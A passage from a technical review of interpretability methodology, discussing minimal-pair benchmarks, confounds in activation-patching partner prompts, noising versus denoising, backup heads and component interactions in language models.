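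log P(good) − log P(bad) ≈ [log P(*m*) + log P(good | *m*)] − [log P(*m*) + log P(bad | *m*)] = log P(good | *m*) − log P(bad | *m*)

When the messages differ, the comparison can mislead. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. Hu and colleagues make the same point with "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". A model may favour the second only because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia".

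They also pooled acceptable and unacceptable sentences, ignoring the pairs. Under five ways of scoring, the chance that a random acceptable sentence outscored a random unacceptable one never exceeded 75 per cent. When sentences were compared within their pairs, the models scored the acceptable one higher about 80 per cent of the time. Pairing therefore gave a modest gain over the best unpaired score, but it does not guarantee a clean comparison.

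### What a simple rule can solve

A high score is evidence of grammatical knowledge only if a model without such knowledge would do badly. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule for each of the 67 BLiMP sets, based only on word order or the presence of certain words. In four of the six sets on subject-verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb. In the other two, the subject is always the first noun, so "agree with the first noun" is enough. Their rules averaged 84.35 per cent, slightly more than GPT-2, and were perfect on 14 sets. On Zorro, a similar benchmark with simpler vocabulary, such rules averaged 94 per cent. One Zorro set can be solved by picking the sentence whose third-last word is "the".

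The comparison with GPT-2 is a little unfair, since the people who wrote the rules knew the answers and could tailor a rule to each set. The result shows only that a model could pass much of the benchmark without grammar. BLiMP contains some evidence that GPT-2 did not rely on the first-noun rule. In "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", the verb agrees with the first noun, so "Cheryl" would not affect a model that followed the rule. Yet GPT-2 did 22 points worse when a noun of the opposite number came between subject and verb.

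Warstadt and colleagues warned against drawing broad conclusions from a single set of minimal pairs. Several of their sets test whether a model knows that a question word needs a gap later in the sentence, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find". All the models more or less succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a necessary gap, but failed when it had a gap that shouldn't be there. Someone who saw only the first kind of pair would have concluded that the models knew the rule.

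Newer models still have this problem. In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. The pairs concern words like "anymore", which usually need a negation: "She does not drink milk anymore" is fine, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not for most speakers. Güven and colleagues made the pairs by altering natural sentences, and sorted them by whether a 5-gram model gets them right. The 12 multilingual models averaged 94.5 per cent on the pairs that the 5-gram model solved and 87.7 per cent on the rest. Whether the 5-gram model solved a pair predicted success better than any other factor they examined, including the language and the distance between the negation and the dependent word.

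The gap doesn't show that the models rely on short word sequences. Long distances make a pair harder for both kinds of model, but possibly for different reasons. The models also score 87.7 per cent, far above chance, on pairs that the 5-gram model always gets wrong. The gap shrinks with size, from 13.1 points for a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to 2.8 for one with 27 billion. Easy pairs therefore don't inflate the largest models' overall scores much, but it took running the baseline to find this out.

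### Length and word frequency

Longer sentences and rarer words lower a sentence's probability whether or not it is grammatical. The usual correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. If *p* is the log-probability of the sentence, *u* the sum of its tokens' log-frequencies and *ℓ* its length in tokens, then:

SLOR = (*p* − *u*) / *ℓ*

If both sentences in a pair have the same length and equally common words, *u* and *ℓ* are the same for both, and SLOR picks the same sentence as the raw probability. SLOR can change the choice only when the pair is unbalanced, and then it may correct too much. *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2024) replaced SLOR with (*p* − β*u* + γ) / *ℓ* and fitted β and γ to human ratings of 1,450 sentences. SLOR is the case where β = 1 and γ = 0. The best β was below 1 for every model and tended to be lower for larger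 models, which predict rare words better from context. The fitted version raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17, so one fixed correction doesn't suit all models.

Word frequency affects accuracy on minimal pairs less than it affects the probability of individual sentences. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt all 67 BLiMP sets with common, rare and very rare words. Sentence probability fell steeply as the words became rarer, but the accuracy of seven base models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the common and the very rare words. The losses were concentrated in sets that depend on the properties of particular words. For instance, "All fitters are toiled by most laymen" is unacceptable because "toil" takes no object. Accuracy on agreement fell little, since word endings carry the relevant information.

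Some designers avoid correcting for frequency by choosing other pairs. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tests which verbs can follow "wanna" rather than comparing "wanna" with "want to", because "want to" is much more frequent in the training text. This seems safer, because the designers don't have to estimate the size of the frequency effect.

### Checking the pairs themselves

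A pair can also lack the contrast it is supposed to test. *SLING* (2022) re-examined CLiMP, an earlier Chinese benchmark that researchers had already used to rank models. It checked the first 50 pairs testing a construction that puts the object before the verb, and found at least 19 faulty: six had the wrong sentence marked as acceptable, at least nine had two acceptable sentences, and four made no sense.

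Later benchmarks have put more work into checking their pairs. For *ZhoBLiMP*, a Chinese benchmark with 118 sets, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) had 50 native speakers judge a sample and found 94.6 per cent agreement. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues collected judgements from at least 50 speakers for each handwritten Romanian pair in *BLiMP-RO* (2026), and still set 13 items aside as flawed. When native speakers reviewed a sample from *BLiMPPI*, they flagged a pair as lacking the intended contrast in 9.6 per cent of their judgements, and in 30 per cent of those for English. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the sample deliberately included pairs that the models got badly wrong. Without the review, though, a researcher would have counted the flawed pairs among these as the models' mistakes.

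### Applying this to components

Most of this applies to patching with little change. A researcher can fill the four cells of a factorial table with patching effects instead of ratings, and subtract in the same way. Human checks take little effort, since a few native speakers can read the prompts before patching begins.

Clark's argument applies to templates as well as sentences. Wang and colleagues generated their indirect-object sentences from 15 templates. The sentences contain plenty of different names and places, but for a claim about sentence structure, the sample size is closer to 15.

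Simple baselines are useful for checking a set of prompts before the experiment starts. If the rule "agree with the first noun" gives the right verb for every prompt, the set needs a prompt such as "Near the cabinets the key", where the first noun is not the subject.

A linguist's minimal pair tests a speaker or a model as a whole, so it supports conclusions about what the whole can do but not about what its components do. Warstadt and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and each model's overall accuracy was within about a point of the average. The largest model has more than eight times as many attention heads as the smallest. Their nearly equal scores do not show which heads produce the behaviour in either model, and evidence about that has to come from the intervention.

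## Whether the two prompts differ only in the property of interest

The first premise behind a functional label is that the two prompts differ only in the property the label names. If they also differ in something else, the component could be responding to that difference instead. A pair can also mislead by holding fixed something else the component needs, which the label then omits.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the second fault with two prompts. A model completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" with "America". Patching between these prompts finds components that handle Merkel differently from Biden. It can't reveal a component that handles "political leader", or one that makes the model answer with a country, because such components do the same thing on both prompts and their activations barely differ.

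The Merkel and Biden prompts also differ in more than the property of interest. The two people differ in gender, and their names come from different languages. A head that responds to German-sounding names and a head that retrieves a fact about Merkel would both move the output from "Germany" towards "America". An invented name such as "Angela Schmidt" would help to distinguish them, since only the fact-retrieving head should respond differently to it than to "Angela Merkel".

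Matching the two prompts more closely tends to leave fewer confounds but also to make the contrast miss more components.

### Partner prompts for indirect object identification

Heimersheim and Nanda list several prompts that can be paired with the IOI sentence about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. The table shows only the names because the other words stay the same.

| Partner | Names | Right answer | What changes | What stays fixed |
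|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original) | John and Mary … John | Mary | | |
| New names | Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | Which names appear | The first name is the one that recurs |
| Swapped roles | John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name recurs, and where it first occurs | The two names and their order |
| Swapped positions | Mary and John … John | Mary | The order of the names, and where the recurring one first occurs | Which name recurs, and the answer |
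| No repeated name | John and Mary … Alice | None | Whether any name recurs, and the last name | The first two names and their order |

For swapped positions, Heimersheim and Nanda describe the change as the table does, but their example is "Mary and John … Mary", which also swaps the roles. That prompt is still a useful partner, because it changes which name recurs but keeps the recurring name first.

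Rearranging "John" and "Mary" can change the order of the names, which name recurs, and where that name first occurs. Any two of these properties determine the third, so each of the three possible rearrangements changes exactly two of them. A researcher therefore has to combine results from several pairs of prompts to find out which property matters.

Suppose that patching one head from the prompt with no repeated name lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The head might track which name recurs, where that name first occurred, or only the fact that some name recurs. These labels predict different results for the other partners:

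| Label | New names | Swapped roles | Swapped positions | No repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the recurring name | Effect | Effect | No effect | Effect |
| Tracks its position | No effect | Effect | Effect | Effect |
| Tracks the repetition | No effect | No effect | No effect | Effect |

All three labels predict an effect in the last column, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is about 1. Yet a prompt with three different names is the standard partner for this task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses it for all six versions of the sentences it studies. Wang and colleagues had good reason to introduce it, because they wanted to remove everything the model could use for the task, and a partner that also repeats a name would have left the repetition in place. The prompt is good for finding components that matter, but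 choosing between labels for them requires the other columns.

Wang and colleagues did use other partners for the S-inhibition heads, the four heads that steer the name movers away from the subject. They patched all four together from six sets of prompts and recorded the logit difference:

| Names in the source prompt | Recurring name in its original position | Recurring name in the other position |
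|---|---|---|
| Same name recurs | 3.55 (baseline) | −0.99 |
| Unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name recurs | 1.77 | −3.16 |

This is a factorial design. Changing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9 in every row, while making the other name recur lowers it by about 2 in either column. The heads therefore carry both kinds of information. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7 per cent of the baseline:

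logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other, and "name" is 1, 0 and −1 in the top, middle and bottom rows. A researcher who had tested only swapped roles would have seen the logit difference drop from 3.55 to −3.16, and could have attributed the whole drop to the name.

The −0.99 comes from the swapped-positions partner, for which "Mary" is the right answer in both prompts. The transplanted activations steer the name movers away from the second name, which is "John" in the source prompt and "Mary" in the destination. The two ordinary runs have about the same logit difference, so normalising the effect would mean dividing by roughly zero, and only the raw effect is usable. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, uses answer-preserving partners only to test a finished circuit, on the grounds that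 they give the search nothing to detect. That makes sense for the paraphrases and added distractions it describes, but here a partner with the same answer separated the labels most clearly.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the duplicate token heads and induction heads, which feed the S-inhibition heads. Patching them from prompts that changed the name's position produced at least 88 per cent of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Prompts that changed the name but not its position produced less than 8 per cent of that drop. The output of the duplicate token and induction heads therefore mostly encodes where the name occurred before.

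"Position" is ambiguous here, because swapping John and Mary changes both where the first "John" appears and how far it is from the second. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the names. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the heads seem to rely on the distance.

### Letters and contents in multiple-choice questions

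Option A normally comes first in a multiple-choice question and option B second, so an activation that predicts the answer "B" could represent either the letter or the second position in the list.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated the right option's place in the list from its letter in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained classifiers to identify the right option from the model's activations on ordinary science questions, where each letter always has the same place and the two can't be distinguished. They then shuffled the letters but left the options in the same order. Just after the last option, in the middle layers, the classifiers could still identify the right option's place but not its new letter. Just before the answer, in the late layers, they could identify the letter but not the place. Wong and colleagues infer that the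 models first choose an option and later look up its letter.

They also ran a patching experiment on the activation at the line break after each option. A classifier supplied a direction in activation space that indicates whether the option is right. They copied only the amount of activation along that direction and left the rest unchanged:

patched activation = destination activation + (*s*(source) − *s*(destination)) **w**

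Here **w** is the unit-length direction, and *s* is the amount of activation along it. The partner prompt had either the letters or the contents of two options swapped. This makes it unclear which options correspond across the two prompts, so Wong and colleagues matched them by letter in one experiment and by content in another. A score of 0 means patching had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the logit of the source prompt's answer.

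| Model | Partner swaps | Direction only, matched by letter | Direction only, matched by content | Whole activation, matched by letter | Whole activation, matched by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Letters | 0.870 | −0.01 | 0.937 | 1.02 |
| Llama | Contents | 0.747 | −0.281 | 0.178 | 0.702 |
| Qwen | Letters | 0.450 | 0.047 | 0.717 | 0.760 |
| Qwen | Contents | 0.380 | −0.003 | 0.910 | 0.713 |

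Copying along the single direction worked when the options matched by letter, but had no effect or a slightly negative effect when they matched by content. Wong and colleagues conclude that this part of the activation is tied to the letter.

A simpler label, "right option", predicts nearly the same scores. Suppose the object is white, the source prompt has "(A) white, (B) grey", and the partner has "(A) grey, (B) white". Matching by content copies the signal from "white" to "white". That option is right in both prompts, so a direction that only marks the right option has about the same value in each, and copying it should change nothing. Matching by letter copies the signal from a right option to a wrong one, which should make the model choose A. The scores near zero may therefore reflect a pair that held the relevant property fixed. Copying the signal into a third option, with a different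 letter and different content, would distinguish the labels. A signal for "right option" should make the model answer with the third option's letter, while a signal tied to A should make it answer "A".

When the partner swaps contents, matching by content works much better than matching by letter for the whole activation in Llama (0.702 against 0.178), but worse in Qwen (0.713 against 0.910).

The colour questions have a further confound. A typical one reads "This object is white. What color is this object?" The right option is always the colour mentioned in the question, so a component that detects repeated words would look like one that detects right answers. Wong and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on the science questions, which don't usually contain their own answers. In the middle and late layers, it then separated right from wrong options perfectly on the colour questions,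 which would be surprising if it had learned only to detect repetition.

### The docstring circuit

A Python function often comes with a docstring, a description that lists its arguments in order. If the function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has covered "load" and "size", the next line should begin with "files". In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied how a small model makes this prediction. The model predicted the correct argument about 75 per cent of the time.

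At least three procedures give the right answer:

- find "size" in the function's definition and copy the argument after it;
- count the lines of the docstring and copy the argument with the same number;
- ignore the arguments that the docstring has already used and copy the earliest one left.

Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model used at least the first two procedures to some degree. To isolate the first, they added names to the definition so that the other two gave wrong answers.

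The researchers then used three partner prompts. The first replaced the answer in the definition, the second replaced the other arguments in the definition, and the third replaced the arguments in the docstring. Replacing the answer mainly revealed two heads in the last layer that copy it to the output. Replacing the other arguments also revealed earlier heads that help locate the answer, including one that carries the previous argument's name from the docstring. With only the first partner prompt, the researchers could have described how the model copies the answer but not how it selects which name to copy.

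*Case Study*, a critique of this circuit on a website that assesses interpretability claims, argues that the label "variable binding" may be too strong. Binding would mean tracking which name belongs to which argument, while positional copying would mean putting the third argument on the third line. The critique says both make the same predictions on the tested prompts. However, Heimersheim and Janiak included extra names to make copying by line number fail, and their post describes the mechanism as a form of induction without calling it variable binding.

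The label "variable binding" would still go beyond the evidence. A model could find "size" and copy the next name by matching a word and looking at what follows, without representing "files" as an argument of the function. A docstring that describes the arguments out of order might distinguish word matching from variable binding, because the next name in the definition could then be one that the docstring has already covered.

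### Why a benchmark fixes the partner prompt

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for comparing methods that locate components and the information in them. They argue that the partner prompt largely defines the task. For example, if the partner of an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes preferring the indirect object to a random name, rather than simply producing the indirect object.

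Every item in MIB comes with fixed partners, because if research teams chose their own, one method might score higher than another because it was tested on an easier question. Each IOI sentence has eight partners, and each synthetic multiple-choice question has nine. The part of the benchmark that tests circuit-finding methods uses an IOI partner in which no name recurs, while the part that looks for specific information inside activations uses the three rearrangements of the original names. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition on the benchmark that kept the partners fixed.

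Using the same contrast prompt with each method makes the methods comparable, but two methods can agree on a component because the same confound in that prompt affects both. Assigning a function to the component requires results from several contrast prompts that test different alternative explanations.

### Properties that are hard to vary alone

Some properties go together only because of how someone collected the examples. If all the positive reviews in a data set are about restaurants and all the negative ones are about airlines, no pair from it can separate sentiment from topic. A researcher can solve this by writing complaints about restaurants and praise for airlines. Pairs of harmful and harmless requests often need new examples like these, since they tend to differ in topic too.

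In other cases, the language itself links the property of interest to another property. English nouns, for example, nearly always change form when they change number. "Sheep" is an exception, but then another word has to show the number, as in "this sheep" and "these sheep", so the confound moves from the noun to the word before it. The "sheep" pair is still useful, because a head that responds to noun endings should distinguish "manager" from "managers" but treat "sheep" the same in both phrases. An effect that appears across pairs with different confounds is harder to explain by any single confound.

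Gender bias may be harder to isolate. *Case Studies*, an overview on the same website as the docstring critique, says that researchers cannot separate a bias circuit from legitimate processing of gender, and that asking where the bias is located may therefore be the wrong question. For example, Vig and colleagues change "nurse" to "man", which replaces a word that only suggests a pronoun through a stereotype with one that determines it by meaning. The neurons that respond to this change may carry gender whether it comes from a stereotype or from a word's meaning.

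Some pairs come closer to isolating the bias. "The queen said that" and "The nurse said that" both suggest "she", but only the first justifies it. If some component responds differently to the two, researchers might be able to change it without harming the model's use of "queen". If no component does, the model has no separate "bias" part, and researchers won't find one by using better prompts. Whether a property can vary alone therefore depends partly on the model.

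### Whether a confounded pair still helps

A researcher could reply that a confounded pair is good enough to start with, because it still rules out most of the model's components. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how protein models fill in a missing amino acid when the same segment appears twice in a protein. For the second prompt in each pair, they replaced every amino acid in the other copy of the segment with a similar one. This changed both the amino acid that the model should copy and the match between the two segments, so the pair could not show which of these changes a component responds to.

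Even so, the contrast narrowed the search. A fast approximation to patching consistently selected 149 of the 1,152 attention heads in one model. Pomerants and colleagues then measured these heads' attention patterns and outputs to classify them. They found that 99 mostly attended to positions at a fixed distance, 43 favoured particular amino acids, and a small group matched up the repeated segments.

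How well a loose contrast works depends on the behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds circuits by comparing prompts that show a behaviour with prompts that don't, then uses those circuits to steer the model. Its sensitivity test on Gemma-2-2B kept the first set of prompts and replaced the second with unrelated text. For toxic text, the connections in the new circuit overlapped by as little as 0.07 with those in the original, on a scale where 1 means identical, yet the resulting steering vectors were similar and had similar effects. For sycophancy, which was tested with multiple-choice questions, the comparison found nothing usable because the unrelated text lacked the multiple-choice format. The loose contrast was good enough for steering away from toxic text, but anyone labelling individual connections would have had an almost entirely different set to label.

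An unplanned difference between prompts can also make a model seem to handle two kinds of input differently when it doesn't. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied only how common the words were in a copying task and found different circuits for common and rare words. But some connections that might have been labelled "for rare words" also helped with common words, and in all but the smallest of five models, a shared core achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models trained to use two separate rules, so they could probably have detected one here.

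### What tighter control costs

Heimersheim and Janiak's extra names ruled out two rival procedures but also made the docstrings unusual. The model's accuracy fell from about 75 to 56 per cent, with chance at 17 per cent. The circuit they found explains part of how the model completes these unusual docstrings. On ordinary ones, the model may also rely partly on counting lines, and the experiment can't show how much.

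MIB has the same problem in one of its multiple-choice partner prompts, which replaces A, B, C and D with random letters and so breaks the link between a letter and its place on the list. Gemma-2 2B answered all the original questions correctly but only 70 per cent of those with random letters. Qwen-2.5 0.5B dropped from 100 to 52 per cent. Replacing the letters with the numbers 1 to 4 barely lowered accuracy, but it also keeps the link between symbol and place. If a model often fails on the partner prompt, many of the activations a researcher copies from it come from runs in which the model didn't do the task.

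Researchers also tend to discard pairs with unequal numbers of tokens, as *CircuitKIT* does, because patching needs matching positions. In IOI experiments, this favours short, common names that form a single token. Keeping the wording fixed narrows the claim further, because a perfectly matched pair from one template may support a label only for sentences of that form. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that models can use different circuits for the same task when the template changes, and that the possible templates are effectively unlimited.

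Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with pairs that differ as little as possible, to find out what each component responds to, and then using larger changes to confirm a proposed circuit. For the confirmation, the partner prompts should vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The researcher patches all the components *outside* the circuit at once and checks that the model still gives the right answer. If the narrow pairs missed an important component because they held its property fixed, this patch should disrupt it and the model should begin to fail. But the check can only expose a component whose property the wider partners change. If every partner for the Merkel prompt is about another country's leader, neither test will detect a component for "political leader".

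## What swapping an activation shows about a component's contribution

The second premise is that the shift in the output measures what the component contributes in an ordinary run. This can be false even if the two prompts differ only in the property of interest. A swap puts the model into a mixed state, in which one component's activation comes from the other prompt while everything before it stays the same. The resulting shift may be smaller or larger than the component's usual contribution, or the component may affect the output by a different route.

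### Noising and denoising

The clean prompt produces the behaviour the researcher wants to explain, and its partner is the corrupted prompt. **Noising** copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. **Denoising** copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. For a symmetric pair, such as prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre, the same swap can be either. Copying from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run is noising for a researcher explaining "Rome" and denoising for one explaining "Paris".

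The two directions can find different components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a circuit in which component C reads from A and B, and only C affects the output. Suppose A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run:

| A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B | How this state arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Clean run |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Noising A, or denoising B |
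| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Noising B, or denoising A |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Corrupted run |

In the AND arrangement, noising either A or B lowers C from 1 to 0, which shows that both inputs contribute. Denoising only one leaves C at 0 because the other is still corrupted. In the OR arrangement, noising only one input leaves C at 1 because the other is enough, while denoising either one raises C from 0 to 1, so only denoising shows that the inputs contribute. Swapping C itself has an effect in every case.

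Noising A and denoising B produce the same state, with A at 0 and B at 1. The results differ only because the researcher compares that state with the clean run when noising and with the corrupted run when denoising. If the effects of A and B on the output simply added, noising and denoising the same component would give effects of equal size, so a large difference between those two effects suggests that the components interact.

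An effect from noising shows that the component's clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour, given the rest of the clean run. An effect from denoising shows that the clean activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour, given the rest of the corrupted run, but neither result implies the other.

A component can be sufficient to restore a behavior and still normally depend on other components. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already reflects the head's output, so restoring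 it raises the score of "Prize" whatever the head does. Someone who ran only the denoising experiment could wrongly conclude that the neuron completes the phrase without the head.

### Backup heads and overdetermination

A backup head resembles the second input to an OR gate. When a researcher disables a name mover head, a backup name mover takes over part of its job, so the measured effect is smaller than the first head's usual contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backup components make up for about 70 per cent of what the original component added. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower that difference by only 0.6. The experiment would still detect the head but would understate its contribution.

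Mueller relates this to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. If the rocks hit at the same moment, this is **overdetermination**. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes only one throw at a time finds no cause. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, this is **preemption**. Backup heads are an example of preemption. Removing the first head reveals the backup, so a researcher can find backup heads by disabling known components and repeating the search.

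Overdetermination is harder to detect because neither cause gives the researcher a place to start. For example, suppose two neurons feed a component whose output levels off at 1:

B = 1 / (1 + e^−(4A₁ + 4A₂))

When both neurons are at 1, B is 0.9997. Setting either one alone to 0 lowers B by only 0.018, but setting both to 0 lowers it by 0.500. In an experiment that removes one neuron at a time, both would look almost irrelevant.

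Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller recommends more varied prompts, swaps in both directions, and searches that build up a set of components step by step. Denoising would identify both neurons in the example, because raising either from 0 to 1 raises B from 0.5 to 0.98.

It is unclear how often this happens. As of Mueller (2024), researchers had found preemption in language models but had not demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. Mueller notes that parallel causes in a network usually add up, in which case each still has a measurable effect. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does little, especially if the researcher has tried the swap in only one direction.

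### Why dependence need not carry along a chain

Finding that head A affects head B and that head B affects the answer doesn't show that A affects the answer. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

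A component can affect later components without changing the model's answer, because its effects can cancel out. For example, if an early head raises the output of one later head by 1 and also activates another that subtracts 1, changing the early head leaves the answer unchanged.

Mueller gives computer scientist Joseph Halpern's conditions under which the answer does depend on A if B depends on A and the answer depends on B. One set of sufficient conditions is that every route from A to the answer passes through B and that A can bring about every value B can take. A single head or neuron will rarely meet these conditions, because many other components influence it and many routes go around it. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer comes closer, since everything passes through it, but its vector mixes too much information to support a specific label.

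The opposite mistake is to ignore a component because it has little effect on the final answer. Earlier work on Pythia 70M, a very small language model, had found a feature in an attention layer that promotes the next item in an ordered list, but the resulting circuit included no components that fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the feature's own activation instead of the model's answer. He found a chain from features that detect particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The results also suggested that the original feature deals mainly with numbers, which would make a label such as "detects the next item in any ordered list" too broad.

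Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads in a similar way, by measuring their effect through the name movers' queries. The label for an early component often describes a local step of this kind. To show that the component performs the step, researchers have to measure its effect on the component it feeds. They need a separate measurement to show that the step matters for the answer.

### What one swap at a time cannot reveal

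Suppose swapping a head changes the logit difference by 0.5. A researcher who uses that number to explain the whole circuit assumes that the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why patching one component at a time generally can't test this assumption.

A small example shows the problem. Component A feeds component B, and *a* and *b* are their outputs. Both are 0 in the clean run. If a researcher changes A and leaves B alone, B recomputes and takes the same value as A. There are two hypotheses about how the components determine the output:

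| Intervention | *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* | *a* + *b* + *a*(*b* − *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The extra term, *a*(*b* − *a*), is zero whenever *a* = 0 or *b* = *a*. Patching B alone always leaves *a* at 0, and patching A alone always makes *b* equal to *a*. The two hypotheses therefore give the same result whenever only one component is patched, regardless of the values or number of prompts used. Only an experiment that controls both components can distinguish them.

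Under the first hypothesis, raising *b* from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the output, whereas under the second it adds 1 when *a* is 0 and 2 when *a* is 1. The single patch on B correctly measures B's contribution in the clean run under either hypothesis, but it doesn't show what B would contribute after A has changed.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much can go unseen in idealised circuits. They describe each component's output by a single number, assume that one component's output depends on another's along a straight line, and allow the final output to be any polynomial of degree three or less. With two components, such a polynomial has ten coefficients:

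1, *a*, *b*, *a*², *ab*, *b*², *a*³, *a*²*b*, *ab*², *b*³

With two components, there are ten coefficients, and single patches determine only seven independent combinations of them. The other three, or 30 per cent, could be anything. With *k* components, there are (*k* + 3)(*k* + 2)(*k* + 1)/6 coefficients, and single patches determine 1 + 3*k* independent combinations. Five components therefore give 56 coefficients and 16 determined combinations, which leaves 40, or 71.4 per cent, undetermined.

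These percentages depend heavily on the straight-line assumption. If the link between the components is a normalisation step, which rescales a vector, the simplest polynomial that single patches can miss has degree five. If the link is a softmax, single patches miss no polynomial. The percentages are also shares of all possible mechanisms, not weighted by how likely each one is in a trained network.

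In real models, single patches were sensitive to interactions, but only weakly. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention layers. In every run, single patches could in principle distinguish all polynomials of degree three or less. In 171 runs, however, the interaction that the link between the layers made hardest to see was more than ten times as visible, measured by its mean square, when both layers were patched together. This result concerns only how visible an interaction would be if the model had one. The runs share prompts and tasks, so they are not independent.

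### Testing whether a contribution carries over

To find out whether such an interaction exists, Kadu and colleagues returned to indirect object identification and measured four outputs for each combination of values. Let Y(*u*, *v*) be the logit difference when the S-inhibition head has output *u* and the name mover has output *v*, with 0 standing for the clean output. They then computed:

T = Y(*u*, *v*) − Y(*u*, 0) − Y(0, *v*) + Y(0, 0)

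The first two terms give the name mover's effect after the earlier head has changed, and the last two subtract its effect in the clean run. T is zero if the two effects are equal. In the small example, with *u* = *v* = 1, the first hypothesis gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and the second gives 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1.

The interaction was small. Across 31 combinations of head pair and prompt, changing the S-inhibition head changed the name mover's effect by a median of 2.62 per cent of its typical size, averaged over 256 pairs of values in each combination. The largest deviation within a combination had a median of 17.4 per cent. In a preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts, the deviation stayed below both preset limits in all eight sentence templates. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too small to separate from rounding error. Kadu and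 colleagues therefore treat the overall result as exploratory.

For these heads, the result makes it safer to reuse a name mover's measured effect. But the experiment fixed the name mover's output, which S-inhibition heads change by steering the name mover's attention. The result shows that the later layers combine the two outputs almost by addition. If a researcher changes an S-inhibition head and lets the name mover respond, the name mover's output may be quite different, and the 2.62 per cent does not include that change.

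MLP layers in GPT-2 XL give a clearer example of effects that don't add up. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of neighbouring layers while the model recalled facts, and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects. These figures are based on probability, which rises unevenly as logits grow, so the metric may account for some of the excess. However, the joint peak was also at least 20 per cent higher under most of the other combinations of metric and corruption. We therefore can't divide a group's effect among its layers by patching them one at a time.

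Fitting a curve to single-patch results is a poor substitute for running the joint experiment. When Kadu and colleagues used a cubic polynomial fitted to those results to predict T, the median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero every time.

### How the metric and the corruption change the result

Researchers can draw different conclusions from the same swap depending on how they measure the output. Zhang and Nanda used denoising to look for the heads of the indirect object circuit, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured logit difference, they found both negative name movers, the heads that lower the score of the right name, but they missed one of them, head 11.10, when they measured probability.

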